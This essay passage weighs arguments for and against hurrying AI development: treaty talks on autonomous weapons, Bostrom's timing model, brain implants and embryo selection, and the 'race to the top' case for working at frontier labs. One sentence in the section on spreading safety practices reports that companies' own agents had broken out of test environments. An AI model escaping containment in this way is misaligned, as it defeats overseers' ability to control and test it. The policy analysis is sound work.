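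A treaty could in principle remove the fear of facing a faster enemy, because it would bind both armies. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years, and the UN Secretary-General asked them to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for a resolution supporting further talks, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The convention's group of government experts was due to report to its review conference in November 2026, and approached that deadline with a draft of possible rules but no treaty. The group works by consensus, so a single government that expects to need these weapons can block an agreement that nearly all the others want.

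## The medical case, from treatment to enhancement

The medical argument for AI does not depend on fear of an enemy, because patients with lung disease would still need treatment if a treaty removed every autonomous weapon. People make the argument in two ways. Some say that if AI is delayed, patients will die of diseases it would soon have cured. Others say that treatment leads to enhancement, so a device that helps paralysed patients today will become one that healthy people can refuse only at a serious disadvantage.

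### Does delay kill?

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths that the missing AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He also thought medicine was "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

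Failing to invent a cure is not normally murder. If it were, an investor who funded a games company instead of a cancer laboratory would be guilty too. But Andreessen's argument doesn't depend on the word "murder". If AI would cure a disease a year earlier, a year's delay means some patients die who would have lived, and whoever causes the delay has to justify it.

However, a company can't argue both that abstaining would lead to deaths and that its choice makes no difference because others will build the AI anyway. If others will build it, the company's abstaining delays no cures and leads to no additional deaths.

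Amodei, who trained as a biologist, gives the most careful reasons for expecting cures in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that would not only analyse data but also design experiments, direct laboratory robots and invent new methods. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei infers from this that more talent would speed up such discoveries at least tenfold.

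Amodei's evidence is suggestive, but the same few researchers might also keep succeeding because they get the best laboratories and the most money. He calls his predictions guesses, and he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because cells take days to grow and human studies can take years.

Amodei (2026) is no less hopeful in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the essay argues for slowing down. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if developers spent it on safety, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly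 because of AI's benefits. So he accepts that people will die because of a delay, but thinks a limited one is worth it.

### The break-even sum

Suppose that superintelligence would either kill everyone or end all death on the day it arrived. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so 60 million would die during a one-year delay. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million existing people on average. The delay would therefore save more existing people than die during it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.73 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion). *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page that Our World in Data keeps updated, puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, which raises the threshold to 0.77 points.

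Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily justify a year's delay on these grounds, since the delay would only have to lower the risk to about 9.2%. If they put it at 0.5%, even removing the risk entirely would not save enough people to justify the delay.

The calculation favors launching sooner because it assumes that AI would prevent every death at once. If AI prevented only half of them, the threshold would be about 0.37 points. People who die during the delay would also have had to survive the launch. If the risk at launch is around 20%, they lose only an 80% chance of being saved, and this alone would lower the threshold to about 0.58 points.

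The result also depends on whether we count lives or years of life. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill every child, so counting years favours waiting if AI only cures particular diseases. It favours waiting much less if AI could make old people young again, since they would then lose as many years as anyone. The calculation leaves out the pain of people who are ill but not dying, and the wars or pandemics that a safe superintelligence might prevent, both of which favour going ahead sooner.

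The largest omission is people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, while a year's delay would only postpone their births. Anyone who gives future lives even modest weight should accept a long delay for a very small reduction in the risk of extinction.

The sum does not show whether a year's delay would reduce the risk at all. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, argues that this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan's scenario starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, an estimate taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control. A company first spends all its computing power on safety, then follows its original development path with every milestone at most a year late. If safety research is productive enough for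 this rule to keep the danger under a monthly ceiling, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8% or less. Losing control might not kill everyone, but the reduction is at least 67 percentage points, far above the break-even of less than one.

However, waiting can make things worse if safety research achieves almost nothing. In Gan's model, AI systems already in use remain dangerous during a pause, so a longer pause prolongs exposure to that danger. The medical argument against delay is therefore strongest for someone who thinks that the risk is tiny or that safety research will achieve almost nothing.

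### Bostrom's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works through the same trade-off in more detail, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Its simplest model assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. Success would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 years, while failure would kill everyone immediately. Under these assumptions, launching immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching, as long as the chance of failure is below 97%.

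Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice between now and never is rather artificial, so Bostrom next assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best time to launch then depends on how high the risk starts and how fast it falls.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
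|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | wait 8 months | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 1.9 years |

Bostrom favours the longest delays when safety research works at a moderate pace, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress leaves little to gain from waiting. If people care 3% less about each later year, he finds that a 50% risk that never falls is no longer worth taking. If life after superintelligence is also better, he favours launching earlier.

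The table depends heavily on a simplification that overstates the deaths caused by short delays. Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. It also implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number, because most people die late in life. Under his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), where m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m1 is the rate afterwards and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, his figures give a threshold of about 19% and a wait of eight months. With the actual death rate of 0.77%, the threshold is about 6% and the wait is about eleven years. That is a little too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they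 age, but the right answer is still much closer to ten years than to eight months.

The simplification hardly affects the comparison between now and never, but it does affect the advice on how long to wait, which is the advice most likely to interest a government.

Bostrom also thinks a pause would be most useful just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the system itself. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the pauses he recommends at that stage mostly last from a few months to a few years. Somebody would have to be able to stop at that point, when competitors may be only months behind. He lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong, such as development moving to less scrupulous countries, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support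 any particular policy.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly considers their wellbeing, though many of them also care about humanity's future. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

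Bostrom answered similar criticism in the discussion below an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thought that considering only existing people could be part of a sensible view, though he would not argue that it is the correct one. That is fair, since governments give great weight to their present citizens. But the model then can't justify haste without a further argument for leaving out future people. One reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled the species on a slim chance of immortality.

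### What AI has done for patients so far

The best evidence that AI already helps patients comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as in ordinary screening. In the other, an AI program first scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

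| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI therefore found more cancers without more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that it also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, which matters where hospitals are short of radiologists. The difference in cancers found between screenings was small, about 82 cases with AI against 93 without it, and could have been chance, but the trial did establish that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure. It did not test whether fewer women died.

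The program was Transpara 1.7.0, a commercial tool for reading mammograms, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). The trial began recruiting in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Stopping all work on frontier AI that spring would not have affected these women. The researchers spent most of the time since then waiting to see who developed cancer.

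Recent AI played a larger part in developing rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein it blocks and to design the molecule. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. AJMC, a medical journal's news site, reports overlapping margins of error and largely inconclusive results on quality of life. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea. The drug is promising, but nobody yet knows whether it works well enough to approve.

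A larger trial should show whether it does. According to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), the trial will give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico dosed the first patient in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI can produce a drug candidate from nothing in 9 to 18 months, but that "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". A better model might have found the candidate sooner, but it would not have shortened the 52-week dosing period.

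Amodei reasonably replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Researchers need large studies to detect a small benefit and weigh it against side effects. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID within about nine months because the benefit was so clear. An AI that invented much better drugs could therefore shorten trials too. This is harder for drugs against ageing, whose effects may take decades to appear, and Amodei accepts that researchers would need a faster way to test them.

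Specialised systems have produced the clearest medical benefits so far. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, is another such system. Amodei himself calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". In a 2023 reply to Andreessen, Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. The limits on frontier AI that most critics want would not affect mammography software, and hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing general models.

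Specialised and general AI share chips, methods and researchers, and a drug company may soon get more from a general model than from its own software. The virtual biologist that Amodei describes would need frontier AI. But the cancers that a much simpler program has already found aren't evidence that frontier AI will produce cures.

Specialised medicine could weaken the case for hurrying towards superintelligence. Bostrom notes that if effective treatments for ageing arrived first, people would have less to lose by waiting, and he would then favour longer delays.

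### How treatment becomes enhancement

The other medical argument is that, once a treatment works, people won't stop at treating patients. Suppose a company sells a brain implant that lets paralysed people type by thinking. After ten years of improvements, its users can type faster than anyone on a keyboard. A healthy lawyer gets one and finishes her work in half the time. The other lawyers at her firm then have to choose between having the same brain surgery and letting her make partner ahead of them.

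Each step in this story is hard to refuse on its own, as with Kurzweil's dictation software. Few people would deny a paralysed patient the implant, and the lawyer is an adult who chose the surgery for herself.

The last step is driven by positional advantage, the benefit of having more of something than other people. If the firm will appoint one partner, a faster implant helps only the lawyer who has it before the others do. Once they all have one, the partnership may well go to the same person who would have won it without the implants, and everyone has taken the risk of surgery. Some benefits would remain, since the firm's clients get their contracts sooner, and if the implants also made people better at medical research, everyone would gain from the discoveries. But each lawyer would feel pressure to get the implant even if the group gained nothing.

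In its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, worried that people might feel forced to use whatever their rivals used, as athletes do with steroids. The council also doubted that the difference between therapy and enhancement could settle which uses are acceptable, because nobody can say exactly where normal health ends. Its deeper worry was that people might get the results they wanted from a drug or device and lose something valuable about achieving them.

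Height shows how hard it can be to separate treatment from enhancement. In the same year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved growth hormone for very short children who had no hormone deficiency. The approval covered roughly the shortest 1% of children, a group that will always exist however many children take the hormone.

Other treatments have moved more openly into enhancement. The FDA approved Botox for eye-muscle disorders in 1989 and for frown lines in 2002. Ekso Bionics, which makes powered suits that help paralysed patients walk, also developed a vest that supports the arms of car workers. Surgeons have given cochlear implants to about a million people since the 1980s, but the implants have remained a treatment. They give deaf people useful hearing that would still be worse than normal hearing, so a person who hears normally would lose by having one. Healthy people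 adopt a medical technology when it gives them something they lack at a risk they can accept, and so far they have mostly adopted injections, pills and devices they can take off.

### Brain implants in 2026

Brain implants are still far from matching the young lawyer's. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, put its first implant in a human patient in January 2024 and reported 21 trial participants two years later. Most have paralysis and use the device to control a computer. Most of the first patient's electrode threads slipped out of place within weeks, though the company recovered much of the lost performance by changing its software.

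The best results are remarkable for patients but have no use for anyone else. In 2023, Stanford researchers worked with a woman who could no longer speak clearly and turned her brain signals into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. A healthy person who had the operation would risk bleeding and infection for a way of communicating that is slower than speech.

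Investors and governments expect more than this. Musk has said that Neuralink's planned implant for blind people will give them poor vision at first but might eventually give them better than normal sight. The Pentagon's advanced research agency began a programme in 2018 on brain interfaces for healthy soldiers, but it asked for devices that need no surgery, presumably because few healthy soldiers would accept an operation. In 2025 seven Chinese government bodies published a joint plan to build an internationally competitive brain-interface industry by 2030. These plans are good evidence for the incentive claim because they show that people will pay for the research, though they are weaker evidence that healthy people will want the implants.

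### Merging with machines and selecting embryos

Musk has long argued that humans must merge with AI or become irrelevant, and in 2019 he presented Neuralink as a way to do it. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also written about a merge, and in January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company he co-founded. In this version of the argument the competitors are the machines, so no agreement between people could remove the pressure to merge.

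An implant probably would not let anyone keep up with AI, because a faster connection would not make the brain think faster. If an AI can do a day's reasoning in a second, a person connected to it will mostly slow it down, and a rival who lets the AI work alone will win. An implant might still give one lawyer an advantage over another.

Vinge hoped in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he was uneasy about this route. He thought a very fast link might have to be in place while the brain was still developing, which would exclude every adult now alive. He also feared that amplifying individual people would create "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a machine designed from scratch might be kinder.

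The need to merge with machines is also a poor reason to hurry AI. If humans have to improve themselves before machines overtake them, slower AI development gives them more time.

Embryo selection shows the same timing problem more clearly. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise a child's intelligence by testing several embryos and implanting the one with the most promising genes. Choosing the best of ten would add up to about 11.5 IQ points, and choosing the best of a hundred about 19. Repeating selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory could add far more, if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from embryonic cells.

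In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how "if we don't, others will" could apply to choosing embryos. If one country encouraged selection and its children did well, others would fear falling behind in science, business and war, and their objections might weaken. But the figures above assume that scientists can predict intelligence from genes very well. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated that, with the predictors then available, choosing among ten embryos would add only about 2.5 IQ points. A child selected in 2026 also won't join a laboratory or an army until the late 2040s, so embryo selection can't help a government worried about losing an AI race this decade, and the government has plenty of time to see whether other countries go ahead.

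### Can approval rules hold the line?

One objection to the story of the young lawyer is that regulators would have to approve her implant. They weigh a device's benefits against its risks for a particular group of patients. A paralysed man may reasonably accept brain surgery to regain the ability to write to his family. A lawyer who wants to type faster has much less to gain from the same operation, so a company would need far better evidence of safety to sell it to her. A ban on implanting healthy people would also be easier to enforce than a ban on copying software, because the surgery requires a hospital and surgeons can lose their licences.

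The rules have a well-known gap, because a doctor in the United States may generally use an approved device for a purpose that the FDA has not approved. Once implants for paralysis are on the market, a willing surgeon could probably give one to the lawyer. But legislators can close the gap. US law makes it a crime to supply growth hormone for unauthorised uses. Athletes and people hoping to stay young still buy it illegally, but most parents of children of average height have never had to wonder whether other parents are giving it to their children. A rule of this kind doesn't have to stop everyone, as long as it keeps the technology rare enough that people can refuse it without falling behind.

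Differences between countries are harder to deal with. American companies already sell embryo tests that predict intelligence, while British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the fertility regulator has approved. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that some British patients were avoiding this limit by asking their clinics for the embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company. Rich patients could also travel abroad for implants. Despite this problem, most governments have so far restricted human cloning and heritable gene editing, and implants would be easier to restrict because most healthy people do not yet want them.

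## The case for taking part

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had concluded it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from building AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that evening that this was "probably worth a conversation", and in December they and several others announced OpenAI. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the exchange from the record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

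### OpenAI against Google

Altman moved from the futility claim to the lesser-evil defence in two sentences, without saying why Google would be worse. In the rest of the email, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the fifty best researchers, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf, and promised to support regulation. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest future. He seems to have worried mostly about one company controlling the technology. Musk gave a different reason in court in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he traced OpenAI back to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. The story suited Musk's case, since he was suing OpenAI for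 betraying its mission.

Altman's argument could work even if the new company had no influence on Google. Suppose that only the first superintelligence matters, that Google's would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and the newcomer's 5%, and that each company is equally likely to get there first. Adding the newcomer lowers the overall risk from 10% to 7.5%. But competition may lead both companies to cut their testing short. If this raises each company's risk by more than a third, the overall risk will be higher than with Google alone.

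According to Hinton, Google held its chatbots back until ChatGPT left it no choice but to release them. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to unilateral control, according to Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). He may well have been right, but OpenAI prevented a monopoly by competing, which also made Google release its models sooner.

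The founders soon stopped trusting one another with the technology. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind. But they thought the company structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator too. They told Altman they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and admitted that the prospect of financial returns had driven their own decisions.

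Musk later left OpenAI and started a competitor, xAI. Hagy (2023) reported that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and were racing each other to build a superintelligence that would not do so. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found a company called Safe Superintelligence. Each may sincerely have believed that he would be more careful than the others, but at most one of them could be right. A founder's confidence in his own caution is poor evidence that he is careful, since the founder of a reckless company would probably feel it too.

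The lesser-evil defence also requires a careful company to stay careful. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Eight years later the nonprofit's board fired him, allegedly for dishonesty. He regained control after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their careers. A board that cannot dismiss its chief executive would probably struggle to stop him from releasing a dangerous model, although this dispute was not about such a release. In 2024 several senior safety staff left, reportedly because OpenAI had not given their team the 20% of its computing power that it had publicly promised, and OpenAI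 then dissolved the team.

### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. In a March 2025 interview, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said they had been among the first to realise that AI would keep improving as developers added data and computing power. They thought that such a technology needed great care, and did not feel that OpenAI's leaders were taking this seriously. OpenAI's founders had earlier reached the same conclusion about Google and had also responded by starting a company.

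Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company's founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, calls the decision to build a dangerous technology "a calculated bet". The company thinks that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

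Even if powerful AI is coming regardless of what Anthropic does, others may be able to stop it. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that the US government could easily stop the race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines. Anthropic cannot order such a stop, so its bet on taking part could still be a good one. But a company that makes this bet also has good reason to lobby the government to stop the race.

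Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices push others to match them. Under this strategy, Anthropic would make other companies' models safer by publishing safety techniques they could adopt, attracting talented people with responsible practices that rivals would then have to match, and releasing detailed risk analyses so that the public could oversee the industry better. Amodei wants AI to pose less risk than it would have if Anthropic did not exist. He wrote in November 2026 that he does not mean a rush to finish safe AI before others finish an unsafe version, an approach close to what Altman had proposed in 2015.

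That standard is hard to meet if every company's advanced AI is dangerous, whether or not it comes first. If one developer has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and a careful company with a 5% risk joins it, the combined risk rises to 14.5%. To bring the total back to 10%, the newcomer's example would have to cut the other company's risk nearly in half. With four existing developers at 10% each, it would only have to lower each one's risk to about 8.8%. The race to the top is therefore easier to defend in a crowded field, where there are more companies to influence, than it was when Anthropic began. These figures leave out any risk the newcomer adds by making other companies hurry.

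The software designer Andy Matuschak found Anthropic's early account, *Core views on AI safety*, unpersuasive because it left out incentives. In his note *Anthropic*, he argued that the founders, investors and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and he saw no explanation of why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

### Recruits who carry the message

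In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Whenever one of them accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of that practice. "Almost without fail", he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers or the media.

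Competition for staff could work well as a way to spread safety practices, because good AI researchers are scarce and losing five of them is expensive for a company. A rival's managers might adopt the practices to keep their researchers, even if they don't care about safety at all. But they only have to look as if they follow the practices, and candidates cannot easily check what happens inside a company before they join. A published policy will impress candidates more than a careful test that nobody outside the company hears about.

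In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may mention X to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the rival a false impression of what matters to recruits. Asking new employees to pass on a message that flatters their employer makes this more likely. Amodei also doesn't name an X, a company that copied it or a date, so outsiders can't check his account.

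The same mechanism can speed up AI. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* warns that looking serious about safety helps companies lobby politicians, sell to consumers and hire idealistic researchers who then make the models more capable. If Amodei is right about what attracts talented people, this objection is partly right too, because many of them will work on making Claude more powerful.

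### Which practices have spread?

Several safety practices have appeared at one company after another, and in each of these cases Anthropic was earlier than the rivals listed.

| Practice | Anthropic | Rivals | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that ties safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Governments asked for such policies |
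| Published principles for how a model should behave | May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 | DeepMind had trained a chatbot on written rules in 2022 |
| Sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a model | October 2023 | Google DeepMind, April 2024; OpenAI, June 2024 | Other researchers published the method in September 2023 |
| Outside evaluators working inside the company | October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | The White House urged similar steps |

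Amodei's favourite example is the policies on dangerous abilities. They set out which tests a company will run and which protections it must have before it trains or releases a more dangerous model. He said in a 2025 interview that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight, and Meta and xAI took about seventeen. 80,000 Hours says more cautiously that Anthropic's policy "seems to have influenced" OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

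METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, contributed to the idea behind Anthropic's policy and publicly recommended it to other developers. The British government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a third summit in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, while Meta and xAI published theirs in the month of the Paris summit. Anthropic's policy probably gave governments and rivals an example to copy, but the timing suggests that Meta and xAI acted mainly because they had promised governments they would.

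The best evidence of direct influence concerns sparse autoencoders, since the papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind cite and build on Anthropic's work. This is also the easiest kind of copying, because a rival can adopt a published technique with little effort or expense and may improve its own models by doing so. Influence is harder to judge in the latest case, which concerns outside evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them as part of his proposal for slowing AI down, and six METR staff received access much like that of employees. About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A race to the top would produce such a quick response, but both companies were also under pressure that autumn after their own agents had broken out of test environments, and a White House accord recommended similar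 steps to the whole industry.

A company that copies another's policy may not keep to it under pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition from a careless company can therefore lower OpenAI's standards, even if a careful company's example might raise them.

The safety technique that spread furthest did so because it improved the product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It makes models easier to control, and it turned them into chatbots that people would pay for. 80,000 Hours says it has arguably sped up the whole field. Companies did not need a race to the top to adopt this technique, but they do need one to adopt practices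 that cost money or delay a release, and there is much less evidence of them adopting those.

### Leading and following

Amodei says that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company", because a leader has more influence on the others, but he accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, despite many mistakes, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. His clearest example is the first version of Claude, which Anthropic held back for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. The delay did not prevent a race, but it shows that Anthropic was willing to give up a commercial advantage for the sake of caution.

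In a footnote, Amodei adds that a company can set an example without leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which encourages other companies to do both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because a company can race to the top from second place and because he considers even Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. He agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but says that at other times it doesn't.

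Anthropic's history supports Mowshowitz's view of second place. When Anthropic published its policy on dangerous abilities in September 2023, it was clearly behind OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was the best model available. OpenAI still published a similar policy within three months. If Anthropic's example caused this, Anthropic had that influence without the lead that Amodei considers valuable.

There are better reasons for staying near the frontier. 80,000 Hours argues that a responsible company with advanced models can study dangers that do not appear in weaker ones, warn others credibly and use its systems to defend against attacks. Top researchers also prefer to work on the best models, so a company that falls far behind will lose the recruits who spread its message. But a company can keep up with the leaders without being the first to build each more powerful model, though even a close follower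 puts pressure on the leader.

### Should a careful person take the job?

Employees who worry about AI use the same defence. 80,000 Hours says "it's complicated" whether they should work at a frontier company. It thinks some jobs there are among the best in the world for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, especially in safety research, governance and information security. But it warns that the overwhelming majority of jobs, including those in marketing and fundraising as well as research, probably speed up progress towards dangerous systems. It generally advises against work that mainly accelerates AI, and suggests avoiding general roles unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leaders.

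An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that a single researcher hardly speeds up AI progress. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, one more added to those 6,000 would bring forward a year's progress by about an hour and a half. A safety researcher joins a much smaller field and may make a larger difference to it. The adviser added that the argument does not apply to significant companies or funders, so it does not justify founding another OpenAI. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument even for individuals, because people can use it to justify unethical acts.

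80,000 Hours also doubts that employees are as replaceable as the slogan implies. A company usually offers a job to the candidate it thinks will do the work best, so a person who gets an offer will probably do it somewhat better than the next in line. If the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. High salaries and rapid hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, and if they are, an extra employee increases the total work done.

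Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, disagrees, at least about jobs in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He says Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of talented applicants, so if an engineer who worries about AI turns down a job, someone equally good who does not care about existential risk will take it. That person may patch faults in existing models instead of doing research that could help control a superintelligence. It is plausible that the companies have enough good applicants, but less plausible that the replacement would not care about existential risk, because alignment teams attract people who worry about AI. If the next applicant shares the first one's concerns, as may well happen, the lesser-evil defence gives the first little reason to accept, even if refusing would not slow the company down.

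*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the answer to engineers who ask about working at a frontier AI company is always "No". According to the post, the argument "better me than the alternative" assumes three things: that the engineer will not make the models more powerful than a replacement would, that she will make them safer, and that she could not do more good elsewhere. The post concedes that the first may be true, but warns against taking a job where humanity's future might depend on her not doing it too well. It doubts the second because companies turn much safety research into better products, and calls the third a mistake because policy work and independent research organisations need people.

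That last point is strong for anyone with several offers, but weaker for research that needs access to the newest models, which outsiders often lack. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* in May 2026 that frontier companies are among the best places for technical safety research and can put its results into practice, though Redwood Research has done important work from outside. He thinks much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. People who expect one and think alignment research has little hope see an indefinite pause as the only option, while those who think humanity will probably get through and that AI can't be stopped are much keener to join the companies.

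Todd also asks applicants to question their motives, because it is convenient to believe that the most useful job is at a famous company that pays extremely well. He says that people become more like their colleagues, and that those who disagree with their employer's mission tend to leave within a couple of years, as most of OpenAI's especially safety-minded staff did. He suggests that applicants write down in advance what would make them quit and show it to friends who will be blunt. Halberstadt wants employees to announce such limits publicly before they start, and thinks that resigning over one, especially together with colleagues, has more influence than never having joined.

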